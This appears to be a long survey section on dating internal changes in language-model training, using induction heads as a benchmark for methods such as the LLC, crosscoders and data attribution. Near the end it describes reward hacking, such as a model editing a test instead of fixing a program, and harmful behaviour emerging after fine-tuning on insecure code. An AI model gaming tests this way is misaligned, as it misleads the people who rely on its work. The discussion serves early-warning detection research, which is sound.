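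This is a clear detection with a good internal control, but it followed the head scores rather than anticipating them. It also depended on test sequences built to reveal induction. With ordinary text and no token groups, a researcher would have to find the relevant covariances among those for every pair of tokens.

Another experiment, on a 3-million-parameter model, tested whether influence has practical consequences. In separate runs, the researchers gave induction tokens four times their usual weight in the loss during one 500-step window. Without intervention, the heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed or disrupted their formation, and extra weight at steps 2,000 to 2,500 made little difference. Extra weight in windows starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 brought formation forward, to as early as step 5,000. In the unmodified run, influence between induction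 tokens began to strengthen quickly after about step 2,000, so it gave some indication of when the model would respond. But the helpful windows were also the closest to the event, and the experiment can't rule out that this alone explains the result.

### Mechanistic data attribution

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which training texts build a particular head. For each text, they estimated how training on it would change the head's prefix-matching score:

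influence = −(gradient of the text's loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the head's score)

The calculation covers only that head's own parameters, and H approximates the curvature of the loss. A text with a positive value pushes the head towards stronger prefix matching.

The researchers tested the estimates by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, using the original data order and settings. Some runs continued from a public checkpoint. Ignoring the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating those texts made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or duplicating random texts had little effect. Many of the most influential texts were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless repeated characters.

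The induction scores jumped suddenly, but the influential texts were spread evenly over the training steps that Chen and colleagues analysed. This is partly to be expected, because Pythia's training data are shuffled. If the formula evaluates every text with the same model parameters, a text's influence depends on its content and not on when it appeared in training, so shuffling alone would spread the influential texts evenly.

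Two other experiments give stronger evidence that no special batch of data triggers the jump. In Pythia 14M, Chen and colleagues replaced the influential texts from steps 1,400 to 1,500, where the heads emerge, with influential texts from earlier or later in training. All of these replacements worked better than random ones. In another run they ignored 95% of the texts in the window, and the induction score still rose. This fits the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, which predicts that a batch one-twentieth the size needs only about three times as many updates.

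Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads result from steady accumulation, and that influential texts mainly change how quickly training reaches the threshold. Similarly, the loss of the toy model *a* × *b* × *c* drops suddenly even though the data doesn't change at that moment.

Looking for a cause at the same time as the effect would therefore fail here. A researcher who searched for a burst of influential data at step 1,400 would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the jump in the scores was a measurement artefact. If some unusual data happened to arrive at step 1,400, a researcher might instead blame it for a change that had been building for a thousand steps. For gradual causes, comparing runs trained on different data is more informative than matching the timing of data and changes within one run.

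This is consistent with the experiment on the 3-million-parameter model, in which timing mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues changed which texts the model saw in a fixed window, while the other experiment changed when the same kind of token received extra weight. Texts from any stage can help, but only once the model has reached the right point in training.

Chen and colleagues also found that in-context learning improved when they sped up the formation of induction heads and worsened when they held it back. Barez and colleagues note that ablating a head in a finished model cannot show that its formation caused an ability to develop, so interventions during training are better evidence. But repetitive text could also improve in-context learning through other circuits, and Chen and colleagues accept that such hidden factors are possible.

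Mechanistic data attribution cannot discover an unknown event, because the researcher must first specify a target head, a score for what the head does and a time window. It is useful for explaining a change that someone has already found.

### What each method needed in advance

| Method | Models and checkpoints | Test data | Result at the induction transition | Prior knowledge used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
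| Probes (He and colleagues) | Public Pythia 1B and 6.9B | Sentences about grammar, names and numbers | Not tested on induction | The property to decode |
| Spectral signal (Xu) | Public Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE | Random sequences with a repeated token | Rose at or before formation, with unknown false alarms | The induction pattern and the final induction heads |
| Crosscoder on internal vectors (Bayazit and colleagues) | Public Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B | Training text and agreement sentences | Not tested on induction | Checkpoints chosen from accuracy and similarity curves |
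| Crosscoder on output weights (He and colleagues) | Public Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, and OLMo 2 7B | None | Change at steps 512–1,600 in Pythia, perhaps a separate event | None about induction |
| Bayesian influence (*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*) | Public Pythia 14M | Ordinary text | Gradual rise from step 128, no clear date | Groups of tokens, including induction |
| Bayesian influence (same study) | Own Pythia 14M, every 100 steps | Repeated random sequences | Sharp rise just after the head scores | The induction pattern |
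| Mechanistic data attribution (Chen and colleagues) | Own reruns of Pythia 14M to 160M | Training text and a prefix-matching test | No burst of influential data, but changing the data changed the speed | The heads, their score and the time window |

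## What would a fair test of a detection method require?

Researchers have mostly judged the detections described so far by eye. When two curves bend at about the same step, one seems to confirm the other. A fair test would instead give the method a series of checkpoints and have it return the training steps at which it detects changes, each with a range of uncertainty. Researchers would then count its hits, misses and false alarms using a rule written before anyone ran the method. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a developmental method, although most of the parts already exist.

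### Scoring a list of dates

Researchers already have ways to score change-point algorithms, which find where a series of numbers starts to behave differently. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020) compares each algorithm's dates with those that human annotators marked on the same series, and counts a date within a set margin of a marked change as a hit. Precision is the share of reported dates that are hits, and recall is the share of true changes that the algorithm found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026) also counts each true change only once, so an algorithm gains nothing by reporting a cluster of dates around it.

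The 2020 comparison uses a margin of five positions in the series, which needs to change for training runs. Around step 1,000, five public Pythia checkpoints on either side cover steps 32 to 6,000, so this margin would accept almost any early date. A ratio works better, such as a factor of 1.5 on either side of the reference date.

The 2020 scheme adds the first point of the series to both the true and the reported changes, which avoids dividing by zero when a list is empty. This is useful for control runs in which the event can't happen. A method that reports nothing gets a precision of 1, one that reports a single date gets 1/2, and one that reports three gets 1/4.

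Human annotators may also disagree about where a series changes, a problem that *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) faces too. Different measurements of the induction transition similarly give different dates. The 2020 scheme counts a date as a false alarm only if it matches no annotator's date, and it averages recall over the annotators. The prefix-matching, copying and in-context learning scores could each stand in for one annotator, although each extra reference date makes a lucky match more likely.

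Precision is hard to interpret in an ordinary run because it depends on which changes are counted as true. Hoogland and colleagues drew LLC boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 in their two-layer model. If the start of the induction stage at 8,500 is the only true change, then two of five entries are hits (counting the starting point as an entry and a hit), which gives a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.57. If the true changes also include the end of bigram learning, the first previous-token heads and the end of the induction stage, the same boundaries have a precision of 1. It is safer to count false alarms only in control runs and to list unmatched dates in ordinary runs as unexplained.

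A scoring rule also has to stop methods from earning hits with very wide ranges. The simplest way is to publish, next to each hit, the share of training (in log time) that all the method's ranges together cover. If they cover half of it, ranges placed at random would score a hit about half the time.

### Turning a curve into a date

Most developmental methods produce a curve, and a separate rule turns the curve into dates. Hoogland and colleagues used plateaus, but a general change-point algorithm would do the same job. Suppose that a model's best prefix-matching score at eight checkpoints is:

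| Step | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, tries every place to cut the series in two. In its simplest form, it picks the cut with the largest gap between the average before and the average after. Cutting after step 512 gives averages of 0.03 and 0.775, a gap of 0.745. The gap is 0.61 if the cut is one checkpoint earlier and 0.69 if it is one later, so CUSUM places the change between steps 512 and 1,000.

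The software package *ruptures* (2018) can look for several changes at once. In its simplest setting, it finds the cuts that minimize the sum of the points' squared distances from their own segment's average, plus a penalty for every cut. In the example, the squared distances add up to 1.15 with no cuts, 0.043 with a cut after step 512, and 0.002 with a second cut after step 1,000. The algorithm keeps only the first cut with a penalty of 0.1 per cut but keeps both with a penalty of 0.02, so the number of changes it finds depends on the penalty.

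Both algorithms also report a change point when there isn't one. If the scores climb from 0.1 to 0.8 in equal increments, the CUSUM gap is exactly 0.4 wherever the cut goes, so in real data noise would determine the date. With a penalty of 0.1, ruptures cuts the same climb in the middle. The package offers different cost functions for different kinds of change, and *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) presents such algorithms as combinations of parts that users can choose to suit the task. A cost function that fits straight lines would suit training curves better than one that fits steps. Aoyama and colleagues did something similar when they dated induction heads from the first bend in a three-segment fit.

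These choices matter a great deal in practice. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model with the OPT architecture, a Meta design, on 100 million words of text and used both algorithms to date when it learned English grammar. Their test has 67 categories of 1,000 sentence pairs, in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For each category, they tracked the gap between the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on the two kinds of sentence. The dates often disagreed:

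| Group of categories | Number | Average date, CUSUM | Average date, ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct preference early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong preference early, correct late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong preference early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The two methods disagree more on single categories. For one on causative verbs, CUSUM gives step 30,000 of 30,800 and ruptures gives step 8,200. Many CUSUM dates fall close to one end of training, at step 350 or after step 20,000. This may be because the formula Manna and colleagues used leaves out the usual weighting against very uneven cuts. A cut near either end leaves only a few checkpoints on one side, so the average there is noisy, and without the weighting the formula selects such cuts too easily. The ruptures dates cluster nearer the middle. For the categories the model ended up getting right, every one falls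 on one of five checkpoints between steps 3,450 and 9,750. Manna and colleagues think the model's main grammatical structure is in place by about step 6,000, which fits the ruptures dates, but a smooth rise in every category could also produce them.

Without an independent date for when the model learned each rule, researchers can't tell which algorithm is wrong when change-point algorithms disagree. The induction transition has such a date, so researchers could first run a change-point algorithm on the prefix-matching scores themselves. If it can't find the transition there, the fault lies with the algorithm or the checkpoint spacing, not the developmental method.

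Some ordinary settings would fail this check on Pythia. Manna and colleagues ignored a small fraction of checkpoints at each end of the series to avoid edge effects. Ignoring the first tenth of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints would remove everything up to step 4,000, including the whole induction transition.

### How often would a match happen by luck?

A method that reports enough dates will eventually match any event. Suppose that it places its boundaries at random, evenly in log time, between steps 100 and 50,000. This range spans ln(500) = 6.21 units of log time. The dates within a factor of 1.5 of a given event span 2 × ln(1.5) = 0.81 units, or 13% of the range. The probability that at least one of four boundaries lands there is 1 − 0.87⁴, or about 43%. For events well inside the range, other margins and numbers of boundaries give:

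| Margin | One boundary | Four boundaries | Eight boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.1 | 3% | 12% | 22% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 13% | 43% | 67% |
| Factor of 2 | 22% | 64% | 87% |

Four random boundaries have about a 26% chance of placing one within a factor of 1.25 of step 8,500, where the induction stage starts, so matching the start alone is weak evidence unless the match is very close. They have only about a 5% chance of coming that close to both the start and the end, at step 17,000. These figures roughly apply to Hoogland and colleagues' model, which has four boundaries and trained for 50,000 steps.

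Repeating the training run can show that a signal is reproducible, but not that it comes from induction-head formation. If the boundaries were random each time, with a 43% chance of a match per run, the probability of five matches in five runs would be 1.4%. However, a method that responds to some other regular change would give the same date in every run. If that date happened to lie near the induction transition, the method would match all five times without detecting induction heads. To find out whether the signal comes from induction-head formation, researchers need to move or remove that event.

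A method that detects the event in five runs out of five could still miss it often. With a true miss rate of 45%, it would have a 5% chance of five hits in a row, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could therefore be as high as 45%. Lowering this limit below 20% takes 14 hits in a row, and lowering it below 10% takes 29. The same numbers apply to false alarms, so a method with no detections in five control runs could still have a false alarm rate as high as 45%.

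### Controls that move or remove the event

Researchers can prevent the induction transition or change its date on purpose, and they can do this for few other events inside a language model. The table lists the main ways and who has used each:

| Control | What a working method should do | Who has run it, and with which method |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | Report nothing in the two-layer model's induction window | Hoogland and colleagues, with the LLC but different sampler settings |
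| One-layer model with smeared keys | Report a change that the ordinary one-layer model lacks | Olsson and colleagues, with no developmental method beyond their own scores |
| Hapax training, which suppresses copying | Lose most of its signal | Şahin and colleagues, with head scores and the in-context learning score only |
| Very short contexts or too little repetition | Report nothing | Aoyama and colleagues, with the prefix-matching score and related measures only |
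| Different batch or context size | Shift its date along with the heads | Aoyama and colleagues, with the same measures |
| More or less influential text | Shift its date along with the heads | Chen and colleagues, to check mechanistic data attribution, which does not output dates |
| Repeated runs from new starting points | Find the event every time | Hoogland and colleagues, five runs with the LLC, and later work by the same group, four runs with susceptibilities |

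The LLC has been tested with two controls, more than any other method, but both are incomplete. Hoogland and colleagues do not count the boundaries their rule would draw after step 900 in the one-layer model, and they show no head scores for the repeated runs. Nobody appears to have tested a spectral signal, a probe or a crosscoder on a model that cannot form induction heads.

A one-layer model with smeared keys and one without would make the cleanest pair, because they differ by only one parameter per head but only one would go through the transition. If a method gave the same dates for both, it would be responding to something other than the transition.

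Synthetic text allows another close comparison. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on nine kinds of artificial text that differed in how often each token appeared, whether a token affected the next one, and whether tokens fell into categories. They also controlled how much the text repeated itself. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, and 30% of those were followed by the same token as before, only one of the nine kinds of text produced induction heads. It had all the features of natural language they were testing, including a few very common tokens and many rare ones. A researcher could compare that run with the other eight, knowing that all nine had the same amount of repetition.

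Some controls do not fully rule out induction-like behaviour. In Aoyama and colleagues' artificial text where a token has no effect on the next one, no head passed the prefix-matching test, even when the text was extremely repetitive. But other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour in some of those runs. In Hapax training, one head still reached a high score, though gradually. A weak signal in these runs would therefore not necessarily be a false alarm.

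Changing the batch size has a different weakness, because it may also move other events. Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar effect on when models develop attention heads that follow the grammar of a sentence. If the date a method gives moves with the batch size, the method may be tracking one of these other changes. Changing the amount of repetition is more specific, because it mainly affects how strong the induction heads get, not when they form. If the change weakens the heads, a method that tracks them should show a weaker signal at about the same date.

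### A crowded window

In public models, several changes happen close to the induction transition, so it is easy to credit a method with the wrong discovery. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They passed 96 long documents through a model and measured two properties of the internal vectors at each layer. The first is how far a document's average vector lies from the other documents' average, relative to the spread of vectors within the document. The second is the number of directions along which vectors within the document vary. These two numbers trace a path as a document passes through the layers.

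In eight fully trained models from five families, all the paths ended in the same small region, but in most of 156 untrained versions they drifted away from it. Song and colleagues then measured Pythia 1.4B at 19 of its 154 public checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer measurements inside the region jumped from almost zero to the vast majority. Over the same interval, a measure of how much of the movement at one layer carries over to the next fell from roughly 0.5 to near zero. Pythia has no public checkpoint between these two steps, so nobody can tell how fast the jump was.

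Song and colleagues compare this jump to the formation of induction heads but did not measure them. In Pythia 1B, the first head passed Xu's threshold between steps 512 and 1,000, one checkpoint later than the jump. Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts the start of the rise at about step 390, inside the jump. The two changes could therefore be the same event, two stages of one process, or unrelated.

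Whether this counts as a detection would depend on the scoring convention. With a reference date of step 1,000 and a margin of a factor of two, any date from step 500 to step 2,000 is a hit. Dating the jump by the first checkpoint after it would give step 512, a hit, while taking the midpoint in log time would give step 362, a miss.

At step 0, before any training, 89% of the deep-layer measurements already lie inside the region. They leave it early in training and later return. Song and colleagues still assign step 0 to the untrained phase, because the paths are drifting and only happen to pass through the region. This is reasonable, but an automatic rule based only on the share inside the region would detect two changes instead of one.

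Şahin and colleagues saved the Hapax model and its ordinary counterpart at steps 300, 400 and 500, and comparing these checkpoints could largely settle what the jump is. If the jump appears at the same step in both models, it probably has little to do with copying. If it is missing or much weaker in the Hapax model, the case for a link with induction heads is much stronger. The same comparison would help interpret He and colleagues' peak in the output matrix.

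A test is harder to pass by luck if the method must identify heads as well as dates. Five of Pythia 1B's 128 heads appear to qualify as induction heads at step 3,000. Five heads picked at random would include at least one of them 18% of the time and at least two only about 1% of the time. Induction heads tend to sit in certain layers, so a method that favoured those layers would have better odds. Even so, two correct heads are much stronger evidence than one correct date out of four.

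### Baselines and a fixed rule

A method that takes a lot of computing should outperform one that takes little on the same checkpoints. The baseline that takes the least is the slope of the loss, which researchers usually have already. Hoogland and colleagues come close to this comparison by plotting the loss and the weight norm (the overall size of the parameters) next to the LLC, with the same smoothing and slope calculation. For the regression model, they write that two of the four LLC boundaries are clearly visible in the loss, unlike in the language models. However, they do not say which boundaries their rule would draw on the loss and weight norm curves. If the weight norm alone gave the same stages, the 200 hours of computing for the LLC would have added nothing to the dating of those stages.

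The prefix-matching score is a different kind of baseline because it is built on knowledge of what induction heads do, so a method without that knowledge should not be expected to beat it. It shows the best result anyone could get from a given set of checkpoints. A useful baseline between the two is the model's average ranking of the correct token in repeated random sequences. Aoyama and colleagues found that this ranking improved at about the same time as the head scores, while accuracy lagged slightly. If the correct token moves from last place among 50,257 to second, its ranking improves but accuracy does not change.

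Researchers also need to fix the rule before they see the results, because they already know roughly when induction heads form. Even the plateau rule has several settings to choose. If a researcher tries three versions of a rule and keeps the best, and each has an independent 43% chance of a lucky match, the chance that at least one matches is 81%. Different settings on the same curve are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but still above 43%.

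Hiding the answer is difficult, since anyone with the checkpoints can compute the head scores in minutes. One solution is for developers to submit their method as code with all settings fixed, and for somebody else to run it on models the developers have never seen, with different batch sizes, depths and amounts of repetition. Aoyama and colleagues' recipe would suit this, since it trains two-layer models with only 50 million parameters and saves 30 checkpoints over a billion tokens. With a batch of 16 texts, the formula puts the event at about 46 million tokens, between checkpoints at 40 and 50 million, which is a much narrower bracket than Pythia's factor of two. Showing that both error rates are below 10% would take at least 29 runs with the event and 29 without it, and the method would have to classify all of them correctly.

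### Is the event too famous to be a good test?

The most obvious objection is that researchers have already tuned their methods on induction heads, as they did with some sampler settings in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. A method that passes after such tuning may work only on induction heads.

The objection is right that published successes are weaker evidence than they seem, but it applies much less to failures. A method has a serious problem if it misses the induction transition after researchers have studied it for years, or if it reports the transition in a one-layer model, whether or not anyone tuned the method.

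Researchers can also produce many events to tune on, not just the one the objection assumes, because changing the batch size changes the step at which induction heads form. They could tune a method on some training runs and score it on the rest. A method tuned only to flag a change at a particular step would fail on the held-out runs.

Testing on held-out runs would not show whether a method works only for induction heads. Researchers would also have to test it on other changes whose dates they know, such as the end of bigram learning, without adjusting its settings between them.

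## What does success on this event justify elsewhere?

If a developmental method reliably finds the induction transition, we have more reason to believe that an unexplained change it detects at, say, step 40,000 is real. How much more depends on two things that a test on induction heads can't measure: how often real changes occur in the part of training under study, and whether the method's error rates stay the same for other kinds of change.

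### How often a signal would be right

Suppose a method does well on the induction transition, signaling a change in 90% of the checkpoint intervals where one occurred (its sensitivity) and in 20% of the intervals where none did (its false alarm rate). Researchers then run it on 1,000 intervals from other training runs, 100 of which contain a real change. At the same rates, it signals a change in 90 of those 100 intervals and raises false alarms in 180 of the other 900. Only 90 of its 270 signals, or one in three, are correct.

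With sensitivity *s*, false alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of intervals that contain a real change, the formula is

share of signals that are right = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

| Intervals with a real change | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Signals that are right | Silent intervals that hide a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 2% | 83% | 1.1% |
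| 30% | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 20% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 14% | 8.9% |

False alarms lower the share of correct signals more than missed transitions do. In the first row, raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase that share only from 33% to 36%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 2% would increase it to 83%. Yet few researchers have run their method on models that can't go through the induction transition.

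If a method detects all five changes in a test and gives no signal on five controls, its miss rate and false-alarm rate could both still be 45%. At those rates, if 10% of intervals contain real changes, only 12% of the method's signals would be right, barely better than picking intervals at random. Even a perfect score on 29 changes and 29 controls would guarantee only that about half of the signals are right.

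Nobody knows the share of intervals that contain a real change, and it depends on what counts as one. Parameters move at every training step, so if any movement counts, every signal is right but uninformative. If only new circuits as distinct as the induction circuit count, the share is probably small. If such circuits formed in five of the 153 intervals between Pythia's 154 public checkpoints, about 13% of the signals from the method in the first row would be right.

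A second method helps if its errors are independent of the first method's. A signal from the method in the first row multiplies the odds of a real change by 90/20, or 4.5, which raises them from 1:9 to 1:2. A second, independent signal of the same quality raises them to 2.25:1, a probability of 69%. The LLC, the refined LLC and the susceptibilities are far from independent, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence.

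### What makes induction easy to find

All of these figures depend on the assumption that error rates measured on induction heads also apply to other changes. The induction transition has several properties that make it easier to detect than most changes would be, and some methods rely on these properties more than others.

| Property of the induction transition | What relies on it | Difficulty with a change that lacks it |
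|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | LLC stage boundaries, change-point algorithms, peaks in the output-matrix crosscoder | The curve slopes and gives no clear date |
| Early, while the loss is still falling fast | Slope of the loss, LLC | The signal is smaller relative to the noise |
| Visible in the average loss | Slope of the loss, LLC | The signal may disappear altogether |
| Useful on much ordinary text | LLC, Bayesian influence on ordinary text, crosscoders fitted to internal vectors | The sample may contain too few relevant tokens |
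| Simple, with a few heads doing most of the work | Refined LLC, per-head spectral signal, ablation | No single component stands out |
| Recognisable from attention weights | Prefix-matching score, mechanistic data attribution, all reference dates | Nobody can check the method's answer easily |

Induction-head formation is visible in the loss because repeated pairs are common in ordinary text, and this visibility probably matters most in judging whether a method's success would carry over to other events. An ability that affects one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on that token by 2 nats would lower the average loss by only 0.0002 nats. With the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, that would raise the LLC estimate by about 0.004 if the sampled weights gained nothing from the new ability. The estimate rose about 2,000 times as much in the induction stage. The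 new ability would raise the estimate further if it also made the model more fragile elsewhere, but it might not do so.

The main selling point of the LLC is that it could detect "hidden" transitions. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a 2023 LessWrong post by researchers who work on the method, describes these as sudden changes in a network's internal structure that the loss and other routine metrics don't easily show. The loss can hide such a change because it averages over many kinds of prediction, and the LLC estimator works from the same average, so it may miss the change too. Researchers can get around this by measuring the LLC on one kind of text, as Wang and colleagues did with code, but they have to guess in advance which kind matters.

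A change late in Pythia's training would be much easier to date than an early one, provided that the method could detect it at all. The public checkpoints are sparse around step 1,000, but at step 50,000 they are only 2% apart in step count.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks, the heads that mostly attend to the first token, would make a good second test. Researchers can recognise them from attention weights alone, and they end up as a majority of the heads in some models. Xu counted them at ten checkpoints in each of three public models. A head counts as a sink if the first token is its strongest target and gets more than 30 times the attention of an average position. From Xu's layer-by-layer counts, the shares come to:

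| Model | Training step | Share of heads that are sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 512 | 0% |
| Pythia 1B | 3,000 | 11% |
| Pythia 1B | 10,000 | 30% |
| Pythia 1B | 143,000 | 58% |
| OLMo 1B | 25,000 | 0% |
| OLMo 1B | 56,000 | 7% |
| OLMo 1B | 126,000 | 70% |
| OLMo 1B | 1,454,000 | 81% |

Xu calls the change in OLMo a sharp transition and the change in Pythia a gradual ramp. The sampled OLMo checkpoints on either side of the jump are 70,000 steps apart, so the jump could have taken anywhere from a few steps to the whole interval. Even so, the sinks spread much faster in OLMo. Their share rose by about 54 percentage points per doubling of the step number between those checkpoints, compared with about 11 in Pythia between steps 3,000 and 10,000.

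The OLMo checkpoints start too late to date induction-head formation, but they could date this event precisely. If the release has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, as the first OLMo models do, about 70 public checkpoints fall within the jump. The event also comes well after the induction transition. Xu puts the gap at a factor of 10 to 20 in tokens for OLMo and OLMoE, the two models trained on the same corpus. For OLMo, the sampled checkpoints show only a gap of at least a factor of five, since three induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens and fewer than half of the heads were sinks at 117 billion. A method that reported one date in each range would have distinguished two events that researchers can verify separately.

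Sinks can also be used to test whether a method finds the right layers. In all three models, none of the sampled checkpoints had a sink in the first two layers. The first sinks appeared in the middle layers or, in Pythia, in the middle and later layers at once. In Pythia's fifth layer, no heads had sinks at step 3,000, but seven out of eight did at step 10,000. A method that placed the spread of sinks in the first layer would be wrong. The start of the process needs checking before anyone uses it as a reference, because Xu dates OLMo's first sink to step 5,000, but the layer counts show none at step 25,000. Either that sink disappeared again or one of the figures is wrong.

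The same kind of head spreads quickly in OLMo and slowly in Pythia, so a method that detects the spread only in OLMo depends on the change being abrupt. Induction heads alone can't easily reveal this dependence, because they usually form quickly in ordinary language models.

### Heads that follow grammar

Some heads learn to connect words that are grammatically related. In "The dog chased the cat", "chased" is the grammatical parent of "dog". Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, measured this syntactic attention structure as the share of words whose strongest attention link joins them to their parent, using the best head for each type of grammatical relation. They dated its emergence to the first checkpoint where this score passed a threshold, and dated induction heads the same way, using the prefix-matching score. They studied the public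 Pythia models and also trained GPT-2 models with various batch sizes.

Aoyama and Wilcox used the dates of induction-head formation to explain when language models best predict human reading times. People tend to take longer to read a word the less probable it is in its context, so researchers can test how well a model's probabilities predict reading times. In all Pythia models this fit improves until about 2 billion tokens of training and then gets worse, although the loss keeps falling. Earlier work had suggested that 2 billion tokens was itself important. But when Aoyama and Wilcox changed the batch size in their own models, the induction-head transition and the peak in the fit moved together. The match held across three orders of magnitude in tokens and on three of the four reading datasets.

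In this case, researchers found a real change but matched it to the wrong thing, because the public models all shared a training schedule. No measurement on Pythia alone could have shown whether the change was tied to a fixed number of tokens or to an event that happens to occur at that number in those models. Researchers separated the two by changing when the event occurred.

The cause of the decline in fit to reading data is not settled. The decline begins at the same point in one-layer and two-layer models, but a model with no attention layers shows no decline there. One-layer models can't form induction heads, so these heads can't be the whole explanation. In Pythia 70M at 2 billion tokens, removing heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to improve the fit to one of the reading datasets, but results were mixed across other models, checkpoints and datasets. Training with a penalty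 that suppressed specialised heads reduced the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the transition changes how the model learns afterwards, and that the new heads don't directly cause the decline.

Syntactic heads are a weaker second test than attention sinks. In Pythia they appear at about the same time as induction heads, so a method could pass by finding either. They would be useful for testing whether a method that identifies heads can separate the two groups.

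### Grokking

In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 gives 2. The training loss is already very low when the network finds a general solution, so the event is clear in the loss on held-out examples but hardly visible in the training loss. Induction-head formation does produce a bump in the training loss, so grokking is a good check on whether a method needs one.

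The LLC has been partly tested on modular addition. *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, a July 2024 explainer by Olli Järviniemi, describes a study in which networks that memorised had very different coefficients from networks that generalised. Researchers could therefore learn something about generalisation without testing the network on new inputs. But telling these two kinds of solution apart is easier than dating the switch from one to the other during training.

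Theory also gives limited guidance about grokking. If the general solution fits the training data equally well and has the lower LLC, a Bayesian learner would prefer it from the start. The delay would then come from the optimiser, which Watanabe's formula doesn't describe. The LLC should also fall when the model switches to the general solution, so a researcher who looked only for rises would miss the switch.

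In another LessWrong thread, *We have pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT*, a participant asked for the best evidence that the LLC rises with the complexity of the algorithm a model uses, and whether anyone understands any model well enough to assign its circuitry a complexity. Modular addition networks are among the best candidates because researchers have worked out their algorithm in detail, but there is no agreed way to assign a number to its complexity. The compression experiments by Urdshals and colleagues answer a related question by comparing the LLC with something measurable, but they don't involve a known algorithm.

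The developers of the LLC wrote in reply to a comment that grokking is a very specific kind of transition, and that induction heads forming together with in-context learning is closer to the typical case. They don't regard grokking as the main model for what they hope to find. If they are right, the induction transition deserves more weight as a test than grokking does. But nobody has sampled the changes that occur in large models to find out which kind is typical.

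### Changes that matter for safety

Olsson and colleagues suggested that dangerous behaviour, such as reward hacking, might appear as suddenly as induction heads do. A model hacks its reward when it scores well during training in a way its developers didn't intend, such as by editing a test instead of fixing the program.

Unlike induction, reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning, where the model's actions generate its training data. The standard LLC estimator compares losses on a fixed source of data, so researchers would first have to decide which data and which loss to use at each checkpoint. If they used text from before reinforcement learning, the estimate might mostly reflect the model's general drift. If they used the model's latest attempts at its tasks, the data would differ between checkpoints, and the estimate could change without revealing anything new about the parameters.

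Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, offers a more convenient case. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on narrow data, such as insecure computer code, can make a model give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. These runs are short, so researchers can save a checkpoint every few steps, and the same training on equally narrow but harmless data, such as secure code, provides a natural control. No published study appears to have used checkpoints from such a run to test a developmental method that had found the induction transition, so it is unknown whether any of these methods would give a warning.

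Dating the change by behaviour would be harder than dating induction heads. The prefix-matching score comes from a few fixed test sequences and has little noise. Misbehaviour shows up only as a rate over many sampled answers:

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 100 answers include none |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

Researchers need to sample 299 answers at every checkpoint to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer when the true rate is 1%. They also need a judge, human or automated, that makes mistakes much less often than the model misbehaves. If a developmental method signalled a change 50 steps before the first harmful answer, it might have given early warning, or the behaviour might already have been present at a rate too low to notice. Sampling many more answers at the checkpoints around the signal would help to show which was the case.

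Even success on a fine-tuning run might not carry over to other fine-tuning runs, because a model trained on a single narrow dataset may change more crudely and visibly than one trained on a broad mix of conversations. Researchers should therefore test the method on the kind of training they care about.

### The case for looking without a mechanism, and the case against

Hoogland and colleagues present measuring degeneracy as a way to detect changes in a model without knowing the mechanism beforehand. They expect it to reveal only large-scale changes. On this view, researchers would use the LLC to decide where in training to look and other tools to find out what happened there.

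This can be useful even if some dangerous abilities emerge gradually. A reader of *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* asked why anyone should expect such abilities to arrive in discrete jumps, since a subnetwork might gain weight steadily over training. The developers answered that they don't expect all of them to arrive that way, but that the sudden ones are the most important place to start because nobody can anticipate them. They added that a subnetwork can grow steadily while its effect on the model's output does not. The toy model *a* × *b* × *c* from earlier behaves this way. Their answer justifies the choice of target, but it doesn't show that many dangerous abilities emerge suddenly.

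Another reader objected that the most interesting abilities appear only in very large models, and that a complexity measure would reveal little when comparing models as far apart in size as, say, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. The same reader recommended the induction transition as a test because it happens in models small enough to retrain many times. The developers replied that they are interested in changes over one model's training, where the main burden is storing checkpoints.

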